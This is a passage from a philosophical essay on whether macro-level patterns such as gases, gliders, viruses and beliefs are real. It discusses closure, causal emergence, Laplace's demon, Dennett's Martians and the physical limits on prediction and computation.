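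Few regularities outside mathematics meet the second condition exactly. Suppose a gas has just spread out from a corner to fill a box, and someone reverses the velocity of every molecule. The gas will gather in the corner again, although its macro-level state looks like that of an ordinary gas. Franklin and Robertson therefore replace the equals sign with "approximately equals". They say that scientists can sometimes list the exceptions, and that in statistical physics the exceptional states are a tiny fraction of the total. The weaker condition still excludes quantities such as total cholesterol, which doesn't screen off the difference between high-density and low-density cholesterol that matters for heart disease.

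A macro-level regularity is novel only if it differs in type from the regularities beneath it. Two stars that orbit each other may also orbit a black hole together. Their joint centre of mass screens off their separate paths, but it obeys the same law of gravitation as each star, so Franklin and Robertson don't add the pair to the list of what exists. A gas does qualify, because it spreads out irreversibly, while the laws for its particles work equally well in either direction of time.

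Franklin and Robertson's main example is the tobacco mosaic virus, a hollow rod 300 nanometres long made of a strand of RNA and 2,130 identical protein units. The virus makes tobacco leaves mottle, which its amino acids can't do separately. A botanist who knows that a plant carries the active virus can predict the mottling without a list of the virus's molecules. They expect biologists to be able to explain all this from the parts, but don't think such an explanation would make the virus any less real.

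Franklin and Robertson exclude trout-turkeys because nobody can predict what one will do without checking what the trout and the turkey each do and combining the results. They exclude the average position of all philosophers of science for the same reason. This argument is convincing if the macro-level description gives only an average, such as the trout-turkey's centre of mass. But a description that gives the full biological state of both animals screens off their atoms about as well as two separate descriptions would. It still lacks novelty, because no law about the pair goes beyond the laws about trout and the laws about turkeys. So the case against trout-turkeys relies on novelty more than Franklin and Robertson suggest, and novelty is harder to make precise than screening off.

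### A box of fluid

Physicists have worked out the connection between a fluid and its atoms in unusual detail. Wallace considers a sealed box a few centimetres across that contains about 10^24 atoms. A complete micro-level description takes six numbers per atom, or about 6 × 10^24 in total, which change according to Newton's laws and the forces between neighbouring atoms. The fluid description consists of a few smooth functions that give quantities such as density, pressure and temperature at each point in the box. These functions change according to the Navier–Stokes equations.

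Physicists can derive those equations from the laws for atoms, most completely for thin gases. They can also calculate properties such as viscosity, and the results often match measurements. Wallace concludes that part of the information about the atoms has "self-contained and autonomous dynamics", at least approximately. In the clearest derivations he knows, that part consists of the broadest ripples in the distribution of the particles. He distinguishes the fluid from the sum of the atoms because the fluid is continuous, while the atoms are isolated points in empty space.

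The derivation requires assumptions about the initial state, including one that treats past and future differently, so it establishes closure for a range of states but not for every arrangement of atoms. Carroll and Parola, who distinguish several types of emergence, also allow for this. Their definition lets a macro-level theory be approximate and apply only to some micro-level states.

| Type | Condition | Example |
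|---|---|---|
| 0 | The two routes agree, whether or not the system has parts | Classical mechanics as a limit of quantum mechanics |
| 1a | Each large-scale part depends on its own local group of small parts, through a simple rule | A fluid; the Earth's centre of mass |
| 1b | As in 1a, but the rule is no shorter than a list of cases | A glider in the Game of Life |
| 2 | Large-scale variables or interactions that are not local at the small scale | A treaty between countries |
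| 3 | The large-scale theory has features that the small-scale theory lacks | Consciousness, according to some philosophers |

In types 0 to 2, the micro-level state determines the macro-level state. In type 3, the same micro-level state could occur with several macro-level states, so the micro-level laws would not be enough to predict large-scale behaviour.

Carroll and Parola want to avoid calling emergence "novel" or "surprising", because people disagree about what surprises them. They think the length of the rule linking the levels captures some of the same idea, but their own example casts doubt on this. Sixteen small shapes, four for each direction of travel, are enough to define a glider. This list may be hard to shorten, but it is already short, and it is surely not what makes gliders surprising. The two accounts also disagree about centres of mass. Carroll and Parola count the Earth's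 as emergent because astronomers can predict its orbit from so little information, whereas Franklin and Robertson exclude the pair of stars because it obeys no new law.

### Grouping histories by what they predict

In these examples someone already had a good set of macro-level variables. Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues began developing in the late 1980s, is a method for finding such a set. A researcher records a series of observations and compares the histories leading up to different moments. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

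An observer who sees only the blocks in the four-state chain without mixing cannot make the best prediction from the present block alone. The longer the system has been in the left block, the more likely it is to be in state 1, and so the more likely it is to stay. The causal states therefore also have to record how long the system has been in its present block. Magnets have a similar kind of memory. Shalizi and Moore explain in *What Is a Macrostate?* that an iron magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to earlier. A physicist who also measures the magnet's present magnetisation no longer needs that history.

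Shalizi and Moore propose that good macro-level states are those that leave no missing variables to find. For any initial choice of observations, there is essentially one coarsest grouping of histories that keeps all their information about future observations. Once people choose what to observe, the system's dynamics determine whether they need more variables or fewer.

They also measure how efficiently a description predicts, by dividing the information it gives about the future by the information needed to specify its present state. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, the internal energy fluctuates slightly, and specifying it takes 33.3 bits. Of these, 28.9 bits give information about the energy from a millisecond later onward, so the efficiency is 0.87. The micro-level state takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits and has an efficiency of about 0.5 over a nanosecond. Over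 a millisecond its efficiency would be close to zero. But the two figures are for different tasks, since the micro-level description is used to predict every molecule and the macro-level description only the total energy.

Rosas and colleagues make a fairer comparison by keeping the task the same. They ask how well someone can predict the macro-level future from the macro-level past, and how much better someone could predict it from the micro-level past. If the micro-level past adds nothing, they call the macro-level description informationally closed. Their model is software. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b but not on the state of individual electrons in the transistors. They prove that informational closure is equivalent to what they call causal closure, in which every micro-level difference that matters for the macro-level future shows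 up at the macro level. (If the micro-level data leave something out, they treat the causal claim only as a best guess.)

A macro-level description can follow a simple law without being closed in this sense. In the chain with exit probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 and complete mixing, someone who watches the blocks for a long time will see the system leave the left block with probability 0.1, however long it has been there. Someone who could see the exact state would predict the next tick better, but the record of blocks gives no sign of this. The law also fails at first if someone starts the system in state 2. So macro-level data alone can show that a description is not closed, but they can't prove that it is.

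### Causal emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a theory of causal emergence, which implies that a macro-level description can contain more information about causes and effects than the micro-level description beneath it. They measure this with effective information. An imaginary experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often, and effective information is the average number of bits the system's next state gives about which state the experimenter chose.

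*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) gives an example of a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system jumps at random to one of those seven, while the eighth always leads back to itself. The effective information is a little over half a bit. Merging the first seven states into one leaves two macro-level states, each of which always leads back to itself, and raises the effective information to one bit. The paper gives the gain as 0.45 bits.

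The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the gain disappears if we weight the states by how often they occur. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts this for the average over all transitions, but argues that a gain still appears in individual transitions and that the quantity Aaronson used is not traditionally a measure of causation.

The eight-state example supports Aaronson's view. The micro-level experimenter chose the eighth state one time in eight, and the macro-level experimenter chose it half the time. Both would get 0.54 bits if they both chose it one time in eight, and a full bit if they both chose it half the time, so the gain comes entirely from changing the experiment. Merging the states gives a reason to make that change, but this seems closer to a fact about good experiments than to extra causal power. *Emergence and Causality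 in Complex Systems* (2023) reports a similar argument from the philosopher Joe Dewhurst, that the theory is about causal explanation and doesn't establish new causal powers.

The main objection from the standpoint of closure is that a coarse-graining can have high effective information and still predict badly. Suppose we change the example so that state 7 moves to state 8 half the time, and otherwise jumps at random among the first seven as before. If we keep the first seven states together, the macro-level description gives each of them a 7% chance of moving to state 8, but the true chance is 50% for state 7 and zero for the other six. Putting state 7 in its own group gives three groups and an exactly closed description. But the three-group description has only 0.67 bits of effective information, compared with 0.81 for the two-group description, so a researcher who maximised effective information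 would choose the description that predicts worse.

According to the same survey, some coarse-grainings give different answers depending on whether one merges the states before or after combining two time steps. In the four-state chain without mixing, suppose the system is equally likely to start in state 1 or 2. Merging first gives a probability of 0.82 that the system is in the left block two time steps later, while merging afterwards gives the correct probability, 0.8225.

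Supporters of the theory have responded to some of these problems. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) lists the reliance on effective information as a limitation of the original version. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* describes later work that also requires the macro-level state to predict the micro-level state to a set accuracy, and argues that a usable coarse-graining needs both this and approximate closure. The prediction requirement can't be very strict, however, or the pressure of a gas would fail it.

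### What the observer chooses

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* measures failures of closure by the largest difference between the two routes over a chosen set of starting states. If that difference is no more than a chosen tolerance, the description is approximately closed at that tolerance. In the chain with exit probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 and complete mixing, the block description's predictions of which block the system will be in are off by up to 0.05 one tick ahead and at most 0.007 ten ticks ahead. So at a tolerance of 0.01, the description is closed for predictions ten ticks ahead but not one tick ahead. If the system is always equally likely to start in either state of its block, the error is zero at every time.

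These figures are mathematical facts about the chain and the grouping. They would be the same for a predictor that needed no shortcuts, though such a predictor might have no use for them. An observer chooses which quantities to predict and which error, period and starting states matter. For example, if someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, the molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that, according to Shalizi and Moore, each result is useless for predicting the next.

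Simon's method for finding groups involves the same kind of choice, because it starts by setting a threshold and ignoring every weaker link. Covalent bonds, which hold the atoms of a molecule together, have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds between molecules. A threshold just below 80 therefore divides water into separate molecules, while one below 10 joins many of those molecules together. The chemist chooses the threshold, but water's bond energies leave a wide gap between 10 and 80, and any threshold in that gap gives the same molecules.

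Wallace similarly separates the two for fluids. The derivation from atoms is mathematics, but it is partly a matter of convenience whether we treat density as basic and calculate mass from it or do the reverse, and the equations are the same either way. We can choose which errors to ignore for convenience, but not how large they are. Any description counts as closed if we tolerate large enough errors, so calling one closed means little unless we specify the allowed error, the time period and the range of states.

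## Whether an unlimited predictor could do without macro-level patterns

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle at one moment. From these it calculates the whole past and future. Philosophers call it Laplace's demon, and it has no need of a weather map. Someone who doubts that storms, beliefs and markets are part of the world can build an argument on the demon, or on any other unlimited predictor:

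1. The micro-level facts and laws fix everything that happens.
2. An unlimited predictor, which knows those facts and laws and can compute without limit, could work out everything that happens.
3. So an unlimited predictor needs no macro-level patterns.
4. What some predictor can do without is not part of the world.
5. So macro-level patterns are not part of the world.

This is a particular problem for the real patterns view, because Dennett's case for treating gliders and beliefs as real rests largely on the computation they save, and an unlimited predictor has no reason to save computation.

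### Martians on Wall Street

Dennett (1981) answered a version of this objection in *True Believers*, ten years before he wrote about patterns. He argued that a believer is anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. The stance also works on a lectern, if we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so the stance gives us no new predictive power. It gives us a great deal of new power to predict people, but perhaps only because we can't do the physics.

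Robert Nozick suggested the example of Martians so intelligent that humans are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians can do without macro-level patterns because they see clouds of subatomic particles rather than brokers and bids. They can predict days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the Dow Jones average, without ever attributing a belief to anybody. The example raises the question of whether people are believers only for observers with human limitations.

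Dennett argues that even an unlimited predictor could not do without macro-level patterns. He imagines Martians who watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone and predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. The market would have carried on in the same way if he had moved his fingers differently or somebody else had placed the order. Dennett compares this to an engine, which nobody understands without realising that many different devices would work in the spark plug's socket. He argues that the Martians have missed a real pattern if they don't see that many different physical events would have had the same effect on the market.

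He then sets up a prediction contest. A Martian and a human listen as Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. Her husband is calling to say he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour, with two people in it and a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a huge number of interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

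Dennett admits that the story is flawed because a Martian who competes against a human already treats that human as a believer. He concludes that beings that observe, theorise and communicate have to regard themselves as having beliefs, so the Martians can't lack the concept. That seems right about Martians, but it doesn't show that Laplace's demon needs the concept, since the demon could be a bare calculation that never communicates with anyone.

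### Do the micro-level facts fix everything?

Premise 1 is true of the Game of Life, which Dennett calls a toy world that fits Laplace's vision perfectly. Even a person with a pencil can do what Laplace's demon does and work out the Life world's later states from its present one.

In the symposium by Stanford and colleagues, Paul Humphreys points out that the separate states of two entangled particles don't determine their joint state. A complete list of micro-level facts therefore has to include joint states as well as the state of each part. Kyle Stanford goes further and reads Ladyman and Ross as denying that larger-scale patterns depend on those of fundamental physics even in the weak sense that the larger patterns can't differ unless the smaller ones do.

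Franklin and Robertson consider this weak dependence far less controversial than the claim that scientists can derive one theory from another. They mention a theorem of Evert Beth's that links dependence to derivation in special cases. If both theories are written in first-order logic, dependence guarantees that the micro-level vocabulary can define the macro-level terms. In their view, even this wouldn't count against the existence of viruses. A defender of real patterns can grant premise 1, with joint states included. Gliders depend completely on cells, and nobody doubts the existence of gliders on the grounds that they might not.

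Premise 2 needs to be restricted to a demon that stands outside the world and keeps its predictions to itself. If the demon announced its predictions, a lamp could be wired to do the opposite of whatever it announced, and then no announcement to the lamp could be true, however much the demon knew. The argument can continue with a silent demon. If the laws involve chance, the demon gets exact probabilities instead of certainties, which changes little.

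### Three kinds of skipping

The word "needs" in premise 3 is ambiguous. A predictor that skips macro-level patterns might do any of the following:

- make its calculations without macro-level variables, such as prices;
- be unable to answer questions posed in those variables;
- not know which micro-level changes would make no difference.

An unlimited predictor can calculate without using prices, as the Martians do, and nothing in Dennett's reply suggests that they would make a mistake.

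An unlimited predictor that cannot answer questions about prices can always work out how to, using facts it already has. When someone asks whether General Motors will close higher, the Martians' prediction contains the answer as ink on a tape, but to read it they need the coarse-graining that maps arrangements of ink to prices. If nobody supplies this, they can simulate showing every possible tape to a broker and record which tapes make the broker say "up".

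The same goes for knowing which changes would make no difference. Suppose a grid of a million cells is empty except for a single glider, and one extra cell is turned on. If that cell is outside the seven-by-seven square centred on the glider, it has too few live neighbours to survive and goes off at the next tick without affecting any other cell. At least 999,951 of the million possible one-cell changes therefore lead to the same future. The predictor can confirm this by running all million variants, since its computing power is unlimited.

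The stockbroker is a harder case because his finger movements make a lasting difference to the micro-level state. A slightly different movement pushes the air differently, and collisions between molecules amplify the change, so the two futures never become identical again. They match only in what happens in the market. The Martians therefore have to sort futures by what happens in the market before they can discover that the difference in movement didn't matter. They could find this way of sorting without help by trying every possible coarse-graining and keeping those that are closed, meaning that their present state is enough to predict their own future. There are about 50 trillion ways to group just 20 states, so no real investigator would proceed like this, but an unlimited predictor could.

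Dennett is therefore right that there is something to miss, but an unlimited predictor would miss it only if it didn't look. If the Martian in the contest had simulated the same hour thousands of times with small changes in the traffic, it would have seen the car arrive in nearly every run, and the human's prediction would no longer have looked like magic. Dennett says such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", and the proportion of runs in which the car arrives is one way to measure that vigour.

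So Premise 3 is true if it means that an unlimited predictor can calculate without macro-level variables, but false if it means that the predictor could know all the consequences of the micro-level facts and still have no access to the patterns.

### A million generations from a hundred cells

The Game of Life also provides the hardest case for defending gliders by compression. In this case, the game runs for a million generations on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells whose opposite edges join up. At the start, every cell outside a ten-by-ten seed is off, and the seed goes on to fill the grid with gliders and debris.

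The bit map of this history takes a trillion bits, but a program of about 350 bits prints the whole history. The rule takes 18 bits, one for each combination of the nine possible neighbour counts and the cell's current state, on or off. The seed takes 100 bits, the number of generations 20, and the width of the grid 10. The instructions that run the loop take a couple of hundred more.

Gliders therefore do almost nothing to shorten the description of the history. The Kolmogorov complexity K of the history, which is the length of its shortest program, is at most about 350 bits, so no pattern can save more than that. Even 350 bits is less than the typical difference in K between two simple programming languages. Adding a description of a glider to the program saves nothing unless the seed happens to contain one.

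The repaired definition from Suñé and Martínez gives the same result for this dataset. A catalogue of every glider in the history, with dates and positions, carries information about the dataset, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the 350-bit program. The test therefore discards the catalogue if it is more complex than the program.

Their definition does allow gliders back in through another dataset, because a pattern has to be indispensable in only one. Suppose someone records a window of 100 by 100 cells for 1,000 ticks while gliders drift in from outside. The rule now isn't enough, because the record also depends on what crosses the edge. About 400 cells surround the window, so it takes 19 bits to say which of them is on at which tick. As a glider crosses the edge, it turns on cells there 20 times in all, counting each cell at each tick, and listing these takes about 380 bits.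 "A glider enters here, now, in this shape and direction" takes about 22. (A cleverer list would be shorter, but mostly by exploiting the fact that these cells come on in the same few sequences, which amounts to noticing gliders.)

This rescue works only if the record leaves out most of the grid. An unlimited predictor has the whole grid, so the 350 bits are still enough for it.

### Counting the steps

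To see what happens when running time counts, consider only the last generation and suppose it contains 20 gliders and 300 still or flashing objects. Each object takes about 25 bits to describe, 20 for its position and 5 for its type and current shape.

| Description of the last generation | Length | Steps to print it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, seed and number of generations | about 350 bits | about a trillion |
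| List of gliders and other objects | about 8,000 bits | about a million |
| Bit map | 1,000,000 bits | about a million |

The seed is the shortest of the three descriptions, and the list of objects takes no fewer steps to print than the bit map. But the list is best when both length and steps count, because it is the shortest description from which a computer can print the grid in, say, ten million steps. It is also the best starting point for predicting the grid a hundred generations later. Applying the rule to every cell takes a hundred million steps, while moving 20 gliders 25 cells each and checking for collisions takes far fewer.

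Counting steps therefore makes gliders useful again, but only if the number of steps is limited, and an unlimited predictor has no such limit. Ladyman and Ross try to derive a limit from physics by considering only what a "physically possible device" could calculate.

That clause may well exclude Martians who follow Wall Street particle by particle, but it doesn't exclude the seed, because an ordinary laptop can apply the rule a trillion times in less than an hour. Taken literally, the definition also favors the seed over the gliders. It rules out a pattern if a possible device can calculate the data from a real pattern of lower logical depth, which is the number of steps needed to produce something from its shortest program. A program can produce the seed in few steps by copying out its hundred digits. If the only short way to produce the list of objects is to run the whole history, the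 list has greater logical depth, and the seed makes it redundant. The list is valuable because it takes few steps to use, but the definition counts the steps needed to produce it.

McAllister objects instead that the clause breaks his rule against assuming in advance which structures the world contains. He argues that saying which devices are physically possible relies on current physics. Ladyman and Ross do write that a real pattern must be projectible from a perspective that "physics tells us could be physically occupied", but they could drop "tells us" and let the limit depend on what is in fact possible. What exists would then no longer change when physicists revise their theories, although people's opinions about it would.

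An eliminativist, someone who denies that macro-level things exist, can't borrow McAllister's complaint, because the argument from the demon also relies on a good deal of physics. It starts from the micro-level facts and laws. The more serious weakness of the clause is that it excludes the demon without explaining why existence should depend on what a possible device can do, any more than on what an impossible one can.

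### Why premise 4 proves too much

Under premise 4, anything that some predictor can do without is not part of the world. In the short-seed case, a predictor with the rule and the seed can do without any record of the later generations, so premise 4 implies that no cell exists after the first generation. The same problem arises with Laplace's demon. It can calculate today's atoms from their state a thousand years ago, so it can do without today's atoms. Newton's laws also let it calculate backwards, so it could equally do without the atoms of a thousand years ago.

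The eliminativist will say that today's atoms are different because the demon is trying to predict them, so its answers must include them even if it doesn't need them as inputs. This distinction is sensible, but it makes what the demon needs depend on which questions it is asked. If someone asks for the closing price of General Motors, the demon's answer must include the price too. To exclude the price, premise 4 has to be that a complete set of answers contains only micro-level facts, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

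Dennett has a more direct reply to premise 4. He grants that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but says that how well it would work is an objective fact. By the same reasoning, the list of objects describes the last generation in 8,000 bits and a million steps, whether or not the predictor cares about steps.

### What the demon would leave unexplained

Wallace makes a stronger claim about fluids. He writes that without fluid dynamics, various features of large collections of molecules would be impossible to calculate in practice and "in principle inexplicable". He compares this with what Dennett thinks atom-by-atom predictors of people would miss.

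Whether this applies to the demon depends on what an explanation is. If explaining why the car arrived means knowing that it would also have arrived in different traffic, the demon can find that out by calculating those cases too. If an explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow, the demon may not have one, but it doesn't need one either. So "in principle" seems too strong. Wallace's claim is convincing against a predictor that calculates only the actual history. Against a predictor that draws every consequence of the atomic laws, he would do better to say that those consequences include the equations of fluid dynamics, so the demon already has the explanation.

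Franklin and Robertson rely on screening off, which happens when micro-level detail doesn't change the probability of an outcome once the macro-level fact is known. They insist that this is a feature of the world and not of anyone's descriptions. They are right about the kettle, since water at 100°C boils and the demon's knowledge of each molecule hardly changes the probability of boiling.

Franklin and Robertson allow a macro-level regularity to hold with any probability, so "a tossed coin lands heads half the time" should be eligible. But if the laws are deterministic, the complete micro-level state of a toss gives heads a probability of 1 or 0. For the demon, the fact that someone tossed the coin therefore screens off nothing. It screens off only descriptions that leave out enough detail about the toss. In a deterministic world, exact screening off by a macro-level fact holds for every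 possible predictor only if that fact makes the outcome certain or impossible. The approximate version that Franklin and Robertson prefer requires the outcome to be nearly certain or nearly impossible. Unlike the kettle example, many regularities in medicine and economics are far from meeting that condition, as the coin toss is.

The complete micro-level state fixes the macro-level state and therefore always screens it off. Once the demon knows the positions and velocities of the molecules, it learns nothing new about the kettle from the temperature. So if the temperature screens off the molecular details, that shows the temperature is enough to predict the boiling, but not that the molecular details are insufficient.

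### The eliminativist's answer

An eliminativist can accept everything true in these replies. The micro-level facts, the laws and some mathematics together imply which variants lead to the same future, which coarse-grainings are closed and how many steps a calculation takes. On this view, a demon that discovers a pattern has only drawn another conclusion about cells or atoms, so there is no reason to count the pattern as something more.

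A macro-level pattern may be nothing more than what its physical parts do and still exist. The philosopher Alyssa Ney, whom Franklin and Robertson quote, describes reductionists as hoping either to identify each phenomenon with something physical or to eliminate it. If a belief turns out to be a pattern in what neurons and muscles do, it has been identified with something physical, so beliefs exist. An unlimited predictor could calculate everything else from a complete micro-level description, but the eliminativist needs another argument to conclude that beliefs don't exist.

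The best known candidate is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which concerns causes. Suppose the broker's decision to buy causes his fingers to dial. The decision depends on the state of his brain, and that state, together with the laws of physics, is enough to make his fingers move. If the decision is distinct from the brain state, the movement has two sufficient causes, as when two marksmen hit the same target at the same instant. It would be absurd to suppose this happens whenever anyone acts. So either the decision is not distinct from the brain state, or it does not cause the movement. The argument would apply equally to storms, viruses and gliders.

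Franklin and Robertson assume that someone has a satisfactory answer, and they mention that one might explain why having two sufficient causes is harmless here. Comparing the case with the marksmen suggests an explanation. Either marksman could have fired without the other, so it is a coincidence that both did. But given everything else about the broker and his surroundings, he couldn't have been in exactly that brain state without making the decision, so there is no coincidence to explain.

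Dennett's example contains another answer. He says that at some points in society, what happens next depends on whether someone believes or wants a certain thing, and not on any of the countless other ways people can differ. The broker's order would still go through if a few neurons were different but the decision were the same, but not if the decision were different. If a cause is what makes the difference, the decision is a better candidate than the exact brain state, which includes much that made no difference to the order.

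A follower of Kim can reply that this only tells us which description is more informative, and that the neurons are still the real causes. But it isn't clear that there is causation at the micro level either. Some philosophers argue that causal language has no place in physics. If they are right, the particles aren't causes, so they can't replace the broker as one. Ladyman's warning that the cells in the Game of Life don't really act on each other counts against cells as causes just as much as against gliders.

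The argument applies to more than brokers. If lower-level causes always replace those at the level above, then electrons and nuclei replace atoms as causes, and quantum fields replace electrons and nuclei. Since nobody has yet found the bottom level, the argument again leaves Quine's desert empty. Wallace points out that physicists generally expect even space and time to emerge from something deeper. The argument would then also eliminate the particles whose positions and momenta Laplace gave his demon.

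## How limits on computing and measurement make macro-level patterns necessary

An unlimited predictor could make predictions without macro-level variables, but nobody can build one. How close a real machine could come depends on which limits it faces. Some limits come from present equipment, others follow from physics or logic, and a few rest only on the belief that certain problems have no quick solution.

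### A snapshot of one small box

Wallace's box of fluid takes about 6 × 10^24 numbers to describe atom by atom. Computers usually store such a number in 8 bytes, so one snapshot takes about 5 × 10^25 bytes. According to the market research firm IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*, the world's storage devices had an estimated total capacity of 7.9 zettabytes (7.9 × 10^21 bytes) in 2021. The snapshot would have filled them all about 6,000 times. Wasabi, a cloud storage company, relays IDC's projection that capacity would grow by about 19% a year and pass 16 zettabytes by 2025. If that growth continued, the world's total capacity would reach the size of one snapshot in about 2071.

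Compression would shrink the snapshot, but not enough. Shalizi and Moore's figure for argon gas works out to about 25 bits per atom, compared with 384 bits in the calculation above. Further compression would save little, because the molecules of a gas are nearly independent of one another. Even at 25 bits per atom, the snapshot would take about 200 times the capacity projected for 2025.

For the fluid description, we could divide the box into a million small regions and record the density, temperature and three velocity components in each, which takes 40 megabytes.

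### Digits that chaos uses up

Someone also has to measure all these numbers. In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ grows to about δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is a constant called the Lyapunov exponent. If we can tolerate an error of Δ, our predictions are good until

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Measuring one more decimal digit makes δ ten times smaller, which adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to this time. Measuring a million times more precisely adds only six times that amount.

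For the molecules in air, λ is enormous. A molecule is about 0.3 nanometres wide and travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, so a small error in its path grows roughly two hundredfold at each collision. Collisions come about every 0.14 nanoseconds, and each one uses up more than two decimal digits of precision. A 64-bit number holds about 19 digits, and they run out in little more than a nanosecond. Following the molecules for one second would take about 16 billion digits for each number. *Prediction* (2010) likewise notes that each of the roughly 10^25 molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

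No instrument could supply those digits. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a molecule to have such a precise position and momentum at once. Maudlin (2025), in *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory*, adds that even without quantum mechanics, nobody could measure a box of gas that precisely without massively disturbing it. He also points out that nobody on Earth can yet know some relevant facts, such as whether a huge electromagnetic pulse is two days away.

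The pressure of the air is still predictable after that first nanosecond, because it depends very little on which molecule went where. The best reason to think a physical predictor needs macro-level variables is that it can still predict them once its micro-level measurements are useless.

Macro-level descriptions can be chaotic too, though usually on much longer timescales. The Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of a fluid heated from below, have a λ of about 0.9, so each extra digit of precision in the starting point extends predictions by about 2.6 units of time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained a language model to predict this system at a time of 30/λ, when errors have grown about 10^13-fold. They recorded the starting points to 10 bits, which is only enough precision to predict the system until about 7/λ. Knowing the starting point therefore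 gave the model almost no advantage. But the model learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time, and roughly how often the system visits each part.

### What a kilogram can compute

Physics also limits how fast a computer can work. Each operation takes the computer from one distinguishable state to another, and the computer's energy limits how quickly it can make these changes. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives the maximum as 2E/πħ operations per second, where E is the computer's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* considers a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". *Molecular Electronics* gives the laptop's limit as about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second if all its mass counts as usable energy.

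*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) quotes Lloyd's other estimates, that a kilogram could hold about 10^31 bits and that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the limit on speed a thousand times stricter for parallel computation and a billion times stricter for serial computation.

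The snapshot of the box fits well within even the stricter limits. It takes about 4 × 10^26 bits, and Lloyd's kilogram could hold more than 20,000 times that. If a simulation advances by a millionth of a nanosecond per step and uses a hundred operations per atom at each step, one simulated second takes about 10^41 operations, which is also well within the limit. The shortage of storage is therefore due to present technology. But storing every number to 16 billion digits would take more than 10^35 bits, far more than the kilogram could hold.

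A quantum description would be much longer still, because a complete list of micro-level facts has to include joint states. If each particle has two possible states, describing a general joint state of n particles takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles this is about 2 × 10^90, more than the total number of bits Lloyd gives for the universe. A quantum computer with 300 such parts could be in such a state, but nobody could read all the numbers out of it.

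The unlimited predictor could also discover macro-level variables by trying every possible grouping of states and keeping the closed ones. Just 105 states have more than 10^120 groupings, too many to list even with all the operations in the history of the universe. This rules out only exhaustive search, because programmers have quick methods that start from a rough grouping and split a group only where its members behave differently.

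### Predictors inside the world they predict

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a limit on prediction that doesn't depend on the laws of physics. He describes a predictor by two facts about the history of the universe: how someone set the predictor up, including the question they asked, and whether it answered yes or no. It can predict a quantity if, for each possible value, some set-up guarantees that it correctly answers whether the quantity will have that value.

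Every such predictor has a question that it can't reliably answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example in which a predictor answers a question at 11 o'clock about the state of the universe at noon. Let V be the set of states of the universe at 11 in which the predictor answers yes, and let V′ be the set of states that these turn into by noon. The question is whether the universe will be outside V′ at noon. If the predictor answers yes, the universe will be in V′, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside V′, so either answer is wrong.

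This resembles the lamp that does the opposite of whatever a predictor announces, but no lamp is needed because the predictor's answer is part of the universe. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does writing the correct answer into the program.

Wolpert also proved that two predictors can't reliably predict each other if any set-up of one is compatible with any set-up of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will say yes, and Alice whether Bob will say no. Bob is right only if their answers match and Alice only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

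These theorems give little support to the claim that macro-level patterns are necessary. The unanswerable question can be about something as large as a word on a screen, so a predictor can't avoid it by ignoring molecules. Wolpert also says the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want answers to particular questions. For any one quantity, some possible device could predict it.

Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, found a limit that does force a predictor to leave things out. In their toy world, classical particles follow deterministic laws, and the observer is also made of particles. It learns about an object by interacting with it, which can change both. If the observer has only partial information about the initial state of the particles it measures with, it can learn at most half of the object's variables, such as the positions but not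 the momenta, even if its entire physical state counts as its record. The limits are generally stricter for predicting the future than for working out the past.

Halving the list of numbers that describes Wallace's box still leaves 3 × 10^24 of them, and a list of positions without momenta is not a large-scale variable like pressure. So this limit forces the observer to use a many-to-one description, but it doesn't require one with only a few large-scale variables.

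### Irreducible rules with predictable blocks

A related result from *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* is that nobody can build a computer that, for any physical system, correctly predicts any aspect of its future before it happens. Stephen Wolfram suggested that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning the only way to find their state after a million steps is to work through every step. If nature is full of such systems, science might seem to have little hope of predicting it.

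In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for larger-scale descriptions that avoid this problem. They studied elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule specifies the next state for each of the eight possible combinations of these three states, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

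For each rule, they proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. For every possible content of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for N ticks and note what the middle block becomes.
3. Choose a way of sorting the possible contents of a block into fewer symbols.
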